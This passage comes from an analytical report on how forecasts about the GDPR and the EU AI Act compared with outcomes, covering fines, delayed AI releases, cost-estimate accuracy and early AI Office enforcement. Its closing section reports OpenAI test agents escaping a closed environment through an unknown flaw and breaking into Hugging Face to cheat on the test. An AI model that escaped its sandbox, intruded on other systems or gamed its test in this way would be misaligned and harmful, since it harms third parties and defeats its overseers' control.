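G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, explains the difficulty. A developer can't realistically ask millions of strangers for consent to train a model on their data, so it has to rely on legitimate interests. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted this basis for AI, provided that the developer passes the usual test of weighing its aim against people's rights and couldn't reasonably achieve that aim with less personal data. (The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would write this basis for AI into the GDPR.)

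Erasure is harder still, because the only sure way to remove someone's data from a trained model is to train a new one without it. A request for erasure applies to the model only if the model contains personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that models don't. The Board disagreed five months later and said regulators must judge each model separately.

Ireland's records suggest how common these problems are. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including some from Google, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, writes that AI made up a quarter of the commission's contact with companies, and that generative AI made up 79% of the AI contact.

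The Data Protection Commission said its main concerns were transparency and the use of legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has about seven pages on legal bases and about one on automated decisions.

Goodman and Flaxman were partly right about transparency, which was an issue in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. However, the regulator was mostly concerned with what companies tell people before using their data, and it insisted that later disclosure could not make up for failing to tell them beforehand. This duty differs from explaining a decision afterwards, and it doesn't require anyone to understand a neural network.

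Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. In an entry for an international privacy award, the Data Protection Commission (2025) counted 97 recommendations to companies for changes before they began using the data. Dale Sunderland, one of its commissioners, said companies had mostly accepted them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'*. The regulator presents this as proof that innovation and data protection are compatible, a claim that clearly serves its own interests. The total of 180 products also leaves out any that companies abandoned before discussing them with the regulator.

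The GDPR sometimes stops a use of data altogether. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI on people's private messages, obtained through AI agents connected to email and messaging accounts. The Commission took the view in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that such training breaches the GDPR. This is a clear example of the law limiting AI, although many of the people who wrote those messages would presumably welcome the limit.

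### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The most literal case of the GDPR blocking machine learning was in Italy. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, the Italian supervisory authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered a list of changes, and the service returned at the end of the month.

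The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, the first fine under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not reported the breach to the Garante, and had no system for checking users' ages. None of its findings concerned automated decisions.

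The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later because the wrong regulator had imposed it. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin office as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been issued.

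The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record as one fine and "zero survivors". It omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot. It also describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision, but the law firm ADVANT Nctm points out that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully.

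### Products that arrived late

Delays have been more common than bans:

| Product | Delay in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Launch postponed in June 2023, released in July | The Irish regulator's privacy concerns |
| Meta's newest AI models | Held back from June 2024; Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training on Europeans' public posts | The Irish regulator's objections to that training |
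| ChatGPT's advanced voice feature | About four weeks, until 22 October 2024 | Unclear; press reports pointed to the AI Act |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 to February 2025 | Unclear |
| Apple's AI features for the iPhone | Autumn 2024 to spring 2025 | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act |

Only the delays to Bard and Meta's models can clearly be attributed to the GDPR. Meta linked its delay to the law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). The firm also doubted that the AI Act's limits on inferring emotions applied to the voice feature. A commentary in Fortune (2025) nevertheless blamed Europe's "stringent legal landscape" for the whole list. Companies also have their own reasons to blame regulation. According to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers suspected them of delaying products to make a political point.

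GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the best evidence on how often this happens. Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI policy, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% arrived late or never in the EU, and 7% in the UK. The two markets together account for 68 cases, and GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection rules on training. If that share is the same in the EU, regulation held back about 9% of releases there:

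0.11 × (56 ÷ 68) ≈ 0.09

Some press coverage went further. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) attributed the whole 11% to data protection and reported that the rules were stalling AI adoption. But GovAI had counted model releases and didn't measure how many people or companies used the models.

The delays were also rarely serious for anyone who wanted the best available model. Users in the EU once waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, but European developers could build on it from the first day. Meta had the worst record, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. GovAI found no delays to publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

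The British figure is useful because the UK has broadly the same data protection law. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Even a forecaster who understood the GDPR perfectly in 2016 could not have known that regulators would do either.

### Money, chips and American policy

The Center for Data Innovation had mainly forecast Europe's weakness in building AI, which is a separate issue from late releases. Much of that weakness has little to do with data protection. The GDPR doesn't stop governments from spending money on AI, for example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts European governments' commitments to AI contracts at about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from the UK. The US government invested about $20.4 billion in contracts and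 grants over the same period.

Private investment is harder to separate from the law's effects, because studies of venture capital suggest that the GDPR put some investors off Europe. But even if the law had cut AI investment in the EU by 26%, the largest estimated fall in the number of venture deals, undoing that cut would raise investment by about 35%. Europe would still be far behind the United States, where private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025.

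Computing power matters too, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and the GDPR regulates neither. American companies that serve Europeans can't avoid the law by training elsewhere, but they can launch at home first and deal with European regulators later, while a start-up in Paris has to comply before it has any customers.

By 2026, European access to the newest models depended at least partly on the US government. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which was publicly available, and Mythos, which it had offered only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

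## What the forecast errors have in common

Many of the other forecasts, like Goodman and Flaxman's about machine learning, were right in one respect and wrong in another. The table shows scores for twelve forecasts, at least one from each of the seven groups, on direction, size, timing and mechanism. "Cannot be scored" means the forecaster didn't commit to an answer or nobody has measured the outcome.

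| Forecast | Forecaster and funder | Method | Outcome | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms save €2.3 billion a year | European Commission, which wrote the bill | Hours of paperwork × hourly rate × number of firms | Total unknown; firms more exposed to the EU market lost profits | Probably wrong | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Partly right |
| EU loses up to 3.9% of GDP | Bauer and colleagues, for the US Chamber of Commerce | Model of world trade | Effect on GDP unknown; most of the assumed restrictions never took effect | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Wrong |
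| Over half of firms fall short of full compliance at the end of 2018 | Gartner, which sells advice | Not published | Surveys and audits point the same way | Right | Right, but only a threshold | Right | Cannot be scored |
| Firms and public bodies need at least 28,000 data protection officers | IAPP, which certifies privacy staff | Count of large firms and public bodies | About 500,000 organisations had registered an officer by 2019 | Right | Far too low | Cannot be scored | Partly right |
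| FTSE 100 companies pay up to £5 billion a year in fines | Oliver Wyman, a consultancy | 4% of turnover | All British fines come to about £10 million a year | Right | Far too high | Cannot be scored | Wrong |
| Banks pay €4.7 billion in fines over three years | Consult Hyperion, for AllClear ID | Number of breaches × average fine | €67 million in almost seven years, including insurers and consultancies | Right | Far too high | Wrong | Partly right |
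| Maximum fines do not become the norm in Britain | Elizabeth Denham, head of the ICO | The ICO's own record | Fines stayed rare | Right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Right |
| A single lead authority makes enforcement simpler and more consistent | European Commission | Legal argument | Simpler for companies; large cases take six or seven years | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Partly right |
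| Consent rules favour large companies | Campbell and colleagues, academics | Mathematical model | Google gained on other suppliers for some months | Right, at least briefly | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Probably wrong in the market tested |
| The worst-hit sector has 3 to 5% fewer firms | Christensen and colleagues, funded by Google | Cost per firm, put into a model of the economy | Fewer venture deals and probably fewer new apps; number of firms unknown | Probably right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
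| A right to explanation forces an overhaul of machine learning | Goodman and Flaxman, academics | Reading of the legal text | The Court confirmed the right, but companies can keep complex models | Right about the law, wrong about industry | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Wrong |
| Europe falls further behind in AI | Center for Data Innovation, a think tank | Argument without figures | Europe trails; the law's share of the gap is unknown | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Partly right |

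Seven of the twelve forecasters were right, or probably right, about the direction. Only four gave a size that anyone can check, and three of those were far off. The fourth, Gartner, only had to be on the correct side of 50%.

Some of these forecasts were almost certain to get the direction right, so the score for direction overstates the forecasters' skill. For example, the GDPR raised the legal limit on British fines so much that anyone could see the largest ones would rise. Other forecasts got the direction wrong. The Commission probably mistook a cost for a saving, and Oliver Wyman expected small firms to win customers from large ones by using the right to move data.

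Some forecasts were far too low and others far too high. The Commission's staff expected 1,000 extra reports of data breaches a year, but regulators in DLA Piper's latest survey received 443 a day, or about 160,000 a year. That forecast was about 160 times too low, while the forecast of fines for banks was about 160 times too high. The staff estimated that each report would cost €20,000, which was probably too high. At that rate, 160,000 reports would cost €3.2 billion a year, more than the total saving the Commission had forecast.

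### Mistakes that recur

Several forecasters treated one end of a range as the likely value. Oliver Wyman and Consult Hyperion used the legal maximum fine, and Bauer and colleagues assigned every data processor in Europe the costs of a global one. The IAPP used the bottom of the range, and its estimate was too low. NCC Group also used likely maximums, but came much closer because it started from real fines.

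Few forecasters considered how many cases a regulator could finish. The Commission's plan sent the biggest companies' cases to Ireland without ensuring that the Irish regulator would have enough staff, and the consultancies assumed that every breach they counted would end in a fine. The exceptions were the Council's legal service and Denham, who started from her office's record.

The forecasters of 2012 and 2013 estimated the costs of clauses that negotiators later removed or softened. Those changes explain only some of the errors, because the IAPP, Oliver Wyman and Consult Hyperion all had the final text and still made the three largest errors in magnitude in the table. A forecaster who knew what the law said could still be badly wrong about how many organisations it covered or how often regulators would punish them.

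Forecasters also tended to assume that firms would carry on as before and pay the extra cost. In practice, organisations shared data protection officers, websites dropped suppliers and later added new ones, and advertisers bid more to reach the people they could still track. Many firms also adapted by not fully complying. Campbell and colleagues avoided this mistake because their model let both websites and consumers respond to the rule.

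Effects on third parties were easy to miss. The Direct Marketing Association added up the sales its members feared losing without subtracting what their competitors would gain. No forecaster foresaw that people who refused cookies would make everyone else easier to track. Campbell and colleagues were again an exception, predicting that a rule meant to protect consumers would hurt small websites.

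### The record for other laws

Economists have checked similar forecasts for other laws, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' cost forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of their actual cost. The paper generally counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the later estimate.

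Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, summarises two more reviews, one by the US Office of Management and Budget and one for the British environment ministry. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, and Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, add further American rules. Overestimates outnumber underestimates in all five:

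| Review | Rules | Forecast too high | Forecast too low | Accurate or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| US Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British environment ministry, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Morgenstern, federal rules | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, cost per unit | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

These reviews are not independent. The Office of Management and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, and five of Morgenstern's six overestimates come from one study of efficiency standards for household appliances.

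A forecast of total cost can also be too high because fewer firms comply than expected. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. Only 50 comply, and they spend $250,000 each, or $12.5 million. The regulator has overestimated the total by 60% even though it underestimated the cost per complying factory. Something similar happened with a 1976 American rule on coke ovens. Harrington and colleagues found that errors of this kind were common, and that American agencies overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it. If the GDPR cost less than some forecasters feared, widespread non-compliance may be part of the reason, in which case people also got less privacy.

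Some of the other explanations fit the GDPR closely. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), the working paper behind the 2000 article, describes agencies that deliberately estimated a maximum cost because a low figure might embarrass them or weaken the rule in court. Agencies also softened rules days before publication without always revising the estimate. Companies complain when an official estimate is too low but have no reason to complain when it is too high, so high estimates go uncorrected. For instance, within a year the British government had attacked the Commission's forecast of a saving, while Denham had few obvious allies when she attacked the forecasts of enormous fines.

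The most common explanation is that firms find cheaper ways to comply. In the 1970s, officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three. Fraas and colleagues found that for 10 of 13 rules by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), firms complied differently than the agency had expected. For example, the EPA expected most car plants to install equipment to control paint-shop fumes, but carmakers had their suppliers change the paint, which was much cheaper.

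Sometimes the new technology doesn't arrive. The EPA expected fuel companies to produce large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but they didn't. Companies used credits to comply with the agency's renewable fuel rule, and the price of those credits was an upper limit on the rule's effect on fuel prices. In 2013 that price exceeded the EPA's cost forecast by as much as 1,400%, according to Morgenstern.

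The European evidence is thinner. *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation* (Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues, 2006) examined six areas of EU law for the Commission and found that forecasts were often about twice the later cost. People tended to keep citing cost figures based on early drafts after the drafts had changed, as they did with some GDPR figures.

Oosterhuis and colleagues also describe an unusually good forecast. The Dutch government's first national environmental plan was forecast to cost €12.4 billion and actually cost €10.9 billion, so the forecast was only 13% too high. The estimates for individual parts of the plan were much less accurate, but their errors partly cancelled out. The estimate for acid rain was more than double the real cost, while the one for climate policy was 26% too low. They give some of the credit to Dutch statistics on environmental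 spending, which had been good since 1979, whereas nobody forecasting the GDPR's costs had comparable data.

Simpson points out that frequent overestimates don't prove that forecasters are biased. If ten rules were each forecast to cost €10 million, and nine cost €5 million each while the tenth cost €55 million, nine forecasts would be too high but the forecast total of €100 million would be right. Real costs may well follow this pattern, with many cheap rules and a few very expensive ones.

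To test for bias, Simpson fitted a straight line to 18 pairs of forecast and later costs. Unbiased forecasts should give a line with a slope of 1 that passes through zero. His line had a slope of 0.95 and missed zero by 0.09, and neither difference was statistically significant. With so few cases, he could have missed a modest bias. The individual forecasts ranged from a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much, so he concluded that inaccuracy was a bigger problem than bias.

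By that standard, the IAPP's error was within or just beyond the usual range, while the forecast of fines for banks was far outside it. One likely reason is that a regulator's economists can look up the price of a filter, whereas fines depend on what a few officials decide.

### Whether errors followed the forecaster's interest

Most of the big errors in the GDPR forecasts favoured the people who made or paid for the forecasts. The Commission expected its own bill to save money and produce few breach reports. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Direct Marketing Association and AllClear ID paid for or published alarming numbers that suited them. But the IAPP, which would have gained from a high forecast, made one that was far too low. Gartner stood to gain from worrying its clients, but its forecast was right. A forecaster's interest was a fair guide to the direction of an error, but it didn't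 reliably show whether the forecast would be wrong.

Evidence from other laws also suggests that forecasters' interests affect their forecasts. Simpson cites a 1997 review by Hart Hodges of 12 environmental and workplace rules. Industry's cost forecast was too high every time, and more than twice the later cost in 11 cases. American regulators' forecasts also tended to be too high, though by less. This counts against the theory that agencies understate costs to get more regulation, and Harrington and colleagues rejected it for the EPA and the US workplace safety agency.

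The Commission's record looks different. REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register the substances they make or import. The Commission forecast that registration would cost €2.3 billion over 11 years, about a quarter less than the actual cost of about €3 billion, according to ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH*. The chemical industry's association had forecast some €22 billion more than the actual cost, or about eight times as much. ChemSec is a campaign group and had an obvious reason to publicise that comparison. Changes to the law may also explain some of the range in the early forecasts, because the Commission made its estimate after amendments meant to reduce the cost, according to SCI's *REACHing for a price tag*.

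A self-serving error can be honest. Oosterhuis and colleagues found little evidence that industries knowingly gave biased figures. A company that doesn't know whether a rule will pass has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply, so it may quote the price of equipment already on sale.

Forecast errors also depend on what the forecaster sells and when it makes the forecast. Oosterhuis and colleagues note that suppliers of environmental technology may quote low costs to influence a decision on a new law. The GDPR had already passed by 2017, so consultancies had no reason to play down its costs.

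Regulators may be best at forecasting their own conduct, since they control it. Denham's forecast supports this, but it is the only clear case among the GDPR forecasts, and it was not numerical, which would have been easier to get wrong. The Irish regulator expects to collect its fines eventually, but that depends on the courts, so its forecast deserves less weight than Denham's did.

### Which forecasts people remember and check

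The twelve forecasts in the table were all published, and several became well known because their numbers were so large. A forecast of £5 billion in fines makes a better headline than a forecast that fines will be rare. If ten analysts forecast total fines and newspapers quote only the highest figure, anyone who later checks the newspapers will conclude that analysts exaggerate, even if the ten analysts' errors average out to zero. Forecasts that companies made privately for their own budgets may have been much better.

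The twelve forecasts also amount to fewer than twelve independent ones, because several of the forecasters borrowed from one another. Bauer et al. and Christensen et al. both started from the Commission's figures, so an error in those figures could affect all three forecasts. Oliver Wyman and Consult Hyperion both relied on legal maximums, within a few weeks of each other. All twelve forecasts concern a single law, whose enforcement depended heavily on one small country.

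Later researchers mostly measured what was easy to measure. Software can count cookies, apps and a website's suppliers, and commercial databases list venture deals. Nobody has a comparable count of the people who trust online shops more than they used to. Researchers have therefore tested pessimistic forecasts about the GDPR more than hopeful ones, but that doesn't make the hopeful ones more reliable. Morgenstern compared 18 forecasts of the benefits or effectiveness of American rules with the results and found that 10 were too high and 6 too low. A rule meant to reduce salmonella in eggs had no detectable effect on illness.

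The reviews of American rules have the same weakness. Power stations dominate the studies that Fraas and colleagues examined, because government agencies collect detailed data on each boiler. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 working paper used market incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules are a tiny fraction of regulation. Agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight. Morgenstern's project first tried to avoid this problem by studying whole classes of rules, but couldn't get the data. A shortage of cost information often limited what the EPA (2014) could conclude about its own forecasts.

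Some forecasts can never be checked because the rule they describe never took effect. Nobody will find out what it would have cost European companies to report every breach within 24 hours, or to have no legal way of sending data to the United States. If the high estimates of 2012 and 2013 helped persuade negotiators to soften the law, they may have been both accurate and useful, but the change made them impossible to test.

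## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models: forecasts and early record

The best-known forecasts of the AI Act's cost are also hard to check, because they date from 2021 and the law has changed since. That year the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and published its own estimate of the cost. The Center for Data Innovation, which had also forecast that the GDPR would hold back European AI, published a much higher one, which the Brussels think tank CEPS disputed. None of the three could have estimated the cost of the rules for general-purpose models, because the bill didn't contain any. Lawmakers added them after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

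### What providers must do

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act puts duties on the model's provider, the company that develops it and offers it in the EU, wherever that company is based.

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the basic duties of providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

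That term covers the most advanced models, which might cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

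The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums that a computer does. A common rule of thumb gives the approximate number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the weights that the model learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. If a developer trained a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above. The two versions would probably be almost equally capable, but only the second would automatically attract the extra duties. But the law lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the group, and lets the Commission add a model below it.

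A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the other companies but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

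The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules for the whole EU, so complaints don't have to go through a lead authority in Dublin or Luxembourg before a decision. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers to demand documents and to commission independent evaluations of a model, including access to its source code. The Office can also order a provider to fix a problem or take a model off the market.

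The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, the same threshold as under the GDPR. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €3 billion, compared with €4 billion under the GDPR.

### Forecasts about cost and the number of models

According to Bertuzzi, the technology industry has repeatedly forecast that the Act will slow innovation by making companies hire lawyers instead of engineers. Like many forecasts that the GDPR would damage European AI, this one has a direction and a mechanism but no estimate of how much innovation will slow or when.

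Even with an amount, it would be hard to check, because only the extra work counts as a cost of the law. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI was publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the Act and that Microsoft had changed its internal governance and risk management. Without the law, a company might never have published such a summary, but it would surely have done some risk management. If a provider already spends €10 million a year on testing its models and the Act raises that to €12 million, the law has cost it €2 million. A survey that counted everything the provider spends on testing would report €12 million, six times the real cost. The Commission's staff made the same mistake in their 2012 estimate for the GDPR.

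The number of models above the threshold is easier to forecast. Forecasters usually extend the trend in training operations to see when each developer will cross 10²⁵. Suppose every developer's largest training run grows fourfold each year. A developer whose largest run now uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations will reach the threshold in a year, and one at 6.25 × 10²³ will reach it in two. If the Commission leaves the threshold where it is, the extra duties will gradually spread from the few richest laboratories to many more companies.

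This method assumes that developers keep improving their models by training them for longer. If they find ways to get the same ability from less training, a model could become dangerous without reaching the threshold, and the count would understate the risk even if the forecast was correct. The count also depends on what providers disclose. Developers often keep their training methods secret, so an outside count may include a few models that are below the threshold and miss some that are above it. Tech Jacks Solutions reported in 2026 that more than 30 models were above the threshold, a figure that appears to come from the research group Epoch AI.

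### Forecasts about late releases and small providers

Bertuzzi made a more specific forecast on the day the rules became enforceable. He said some of the most advanced models might reach the EU "a few weeks later" than other markets while companies finished their compliance work. He thought the wait might be worth it if it made the models safer.

His forecast has a direction, a rough size and a mechanism. But "some" and "might" make it almost impossible to prove wrong, because one late model would confirm it and even no late models would be consistent with it. A better version would state a share, for instance that in the year after August 2026 at least a tenth of new models will arrive more than two weeks late. GovAI's method of comparing release dates could then show whether the forecast was right. GovAI's finding of no delays in early 2026 is only mild evidence against it, because companies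 may become more careful now that the AI Office can fine them.

A forecaster would also need to check why a release was late. Data protection law and American export controls can keep models from Europeans too, so counting every late release as an effect of the AI Act would exaggerate the Act's influence.

Christensen and colleagues argued that the GDPR would harm small firms because a fixed cost weighs more on them, and the same argument is made about the AI Act's rules and small providers. If the basic documents cost €200,000 to prepare, that is a fifth of the turnover of a company with €1 million in sales, but a negligible share of Google's. The Act reduces this effect because its most demanding duties depend on how much computing went into a model, and few small companies can afford to train one above the threshold. The open-source exemption also helps small developers who publish their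 models.

Small firms that build products on other companies' models may even gain, because the Act entitles them to information they previously had to ask for. Their interests are closer to those of customers than those of providers. According to Soares, one of their trade bodies, the Digital SME Alliance, complained in July 2026 that the EU had reacted to a serious AI incident with "silence". It probably would not have complained about this if enforcement were its main fear.

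Other forecasts concern how the Commission will behave. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Bertuzzi's article that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American business. He had good reason to, since President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" when the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

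Chloé Touzet, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". SaferAI wanted the Commission to act early, so the forecast supported its case. GDPR fines rose steeply after a slow first three years, which is a reason to doubt the forecast.

### From duties on paper to requests for information

The model rules have come into force in stages, and a law passed in 2026 moved the dates for high-risk AI:

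| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can investigate these providers and fine them |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were already on the market in August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk AI, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

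During the first year, providers faced no penalty from the AI Office for ignoring their duties, and several large companies seemed slow to comply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the companies' disclosures about training data remained vague, so authors and artists could not tell whether a company had used their work.

Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The company had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests were much more extensive than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties.

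More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received an information request, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said some providers got no request because her officials were already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Whether a company received a request therefore doesn't show whether the Office suspects it or is satisfied with it.

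Some campaigners had worried that the Office would look only at the most dramatic risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement should not be "headline-driven" or limited to cyberattacks and loss of control. The August requests were broader than she feared, since they also covered copyright.

A company can be fined just for refusing such a request, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) warns that inaccurate answers may also lead to enforcement. So the Office may find it easier to punish a false answer about safety than to prove that a model is unsafe.

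The Office has few people to read the answers. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety team at 36, and the New York Times puts it at about 40. If everyone in both teams worked on the August requests, there would be just over two people for each company. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

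The Irish data protection regulator has about twice as many staff as the whole AI Office, but it must also handle thousands of complaints about ordinary businesses. The AI Office can concentrate on a few dozen providers, and it can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and on outside firms that test models. Hiring is still a problem because the companies it supervises want the same specialists and can pay them more.

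The Office's rules for imposing fines were still a draft in October. Under that draft, the Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). A step taken in year four would extend the deadline to year nine, and another in year eight would extend it only to year ten. The Irish inquiry into Google's location tracking took more than six and a half years, so a strict five-year limit would have ended it without a fine. The restarts protect the Office against companies that stall, but they also reduce the pressure on it to finish.

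As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider or opened a formal proceeding against one. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell published an open letter to EU leaders, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They urged the leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their models, such as how much computing they used. Without that ability, the Office can't easily tell whether a model is above the threshold.

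### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The incident that prompted much of this pressure happened just before the Office got its powers. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released.

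OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in what was meant to be a closed environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

This is close to the loss of control that the Act's systemic risk rules are meant to prevent, but it isn't clear that the Act applied. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market (Springlex, *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times concluded that it was unclear whether the Act covered the intrusion, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

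The exemption exists because developers often don't know how capable a model is until they test it, and imposing every duty before the first test would make testing slower and more expensive. It also rests on the assumption that tests don't affect anything outside them.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a Commission official told Euronews that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the intrusion affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

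Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

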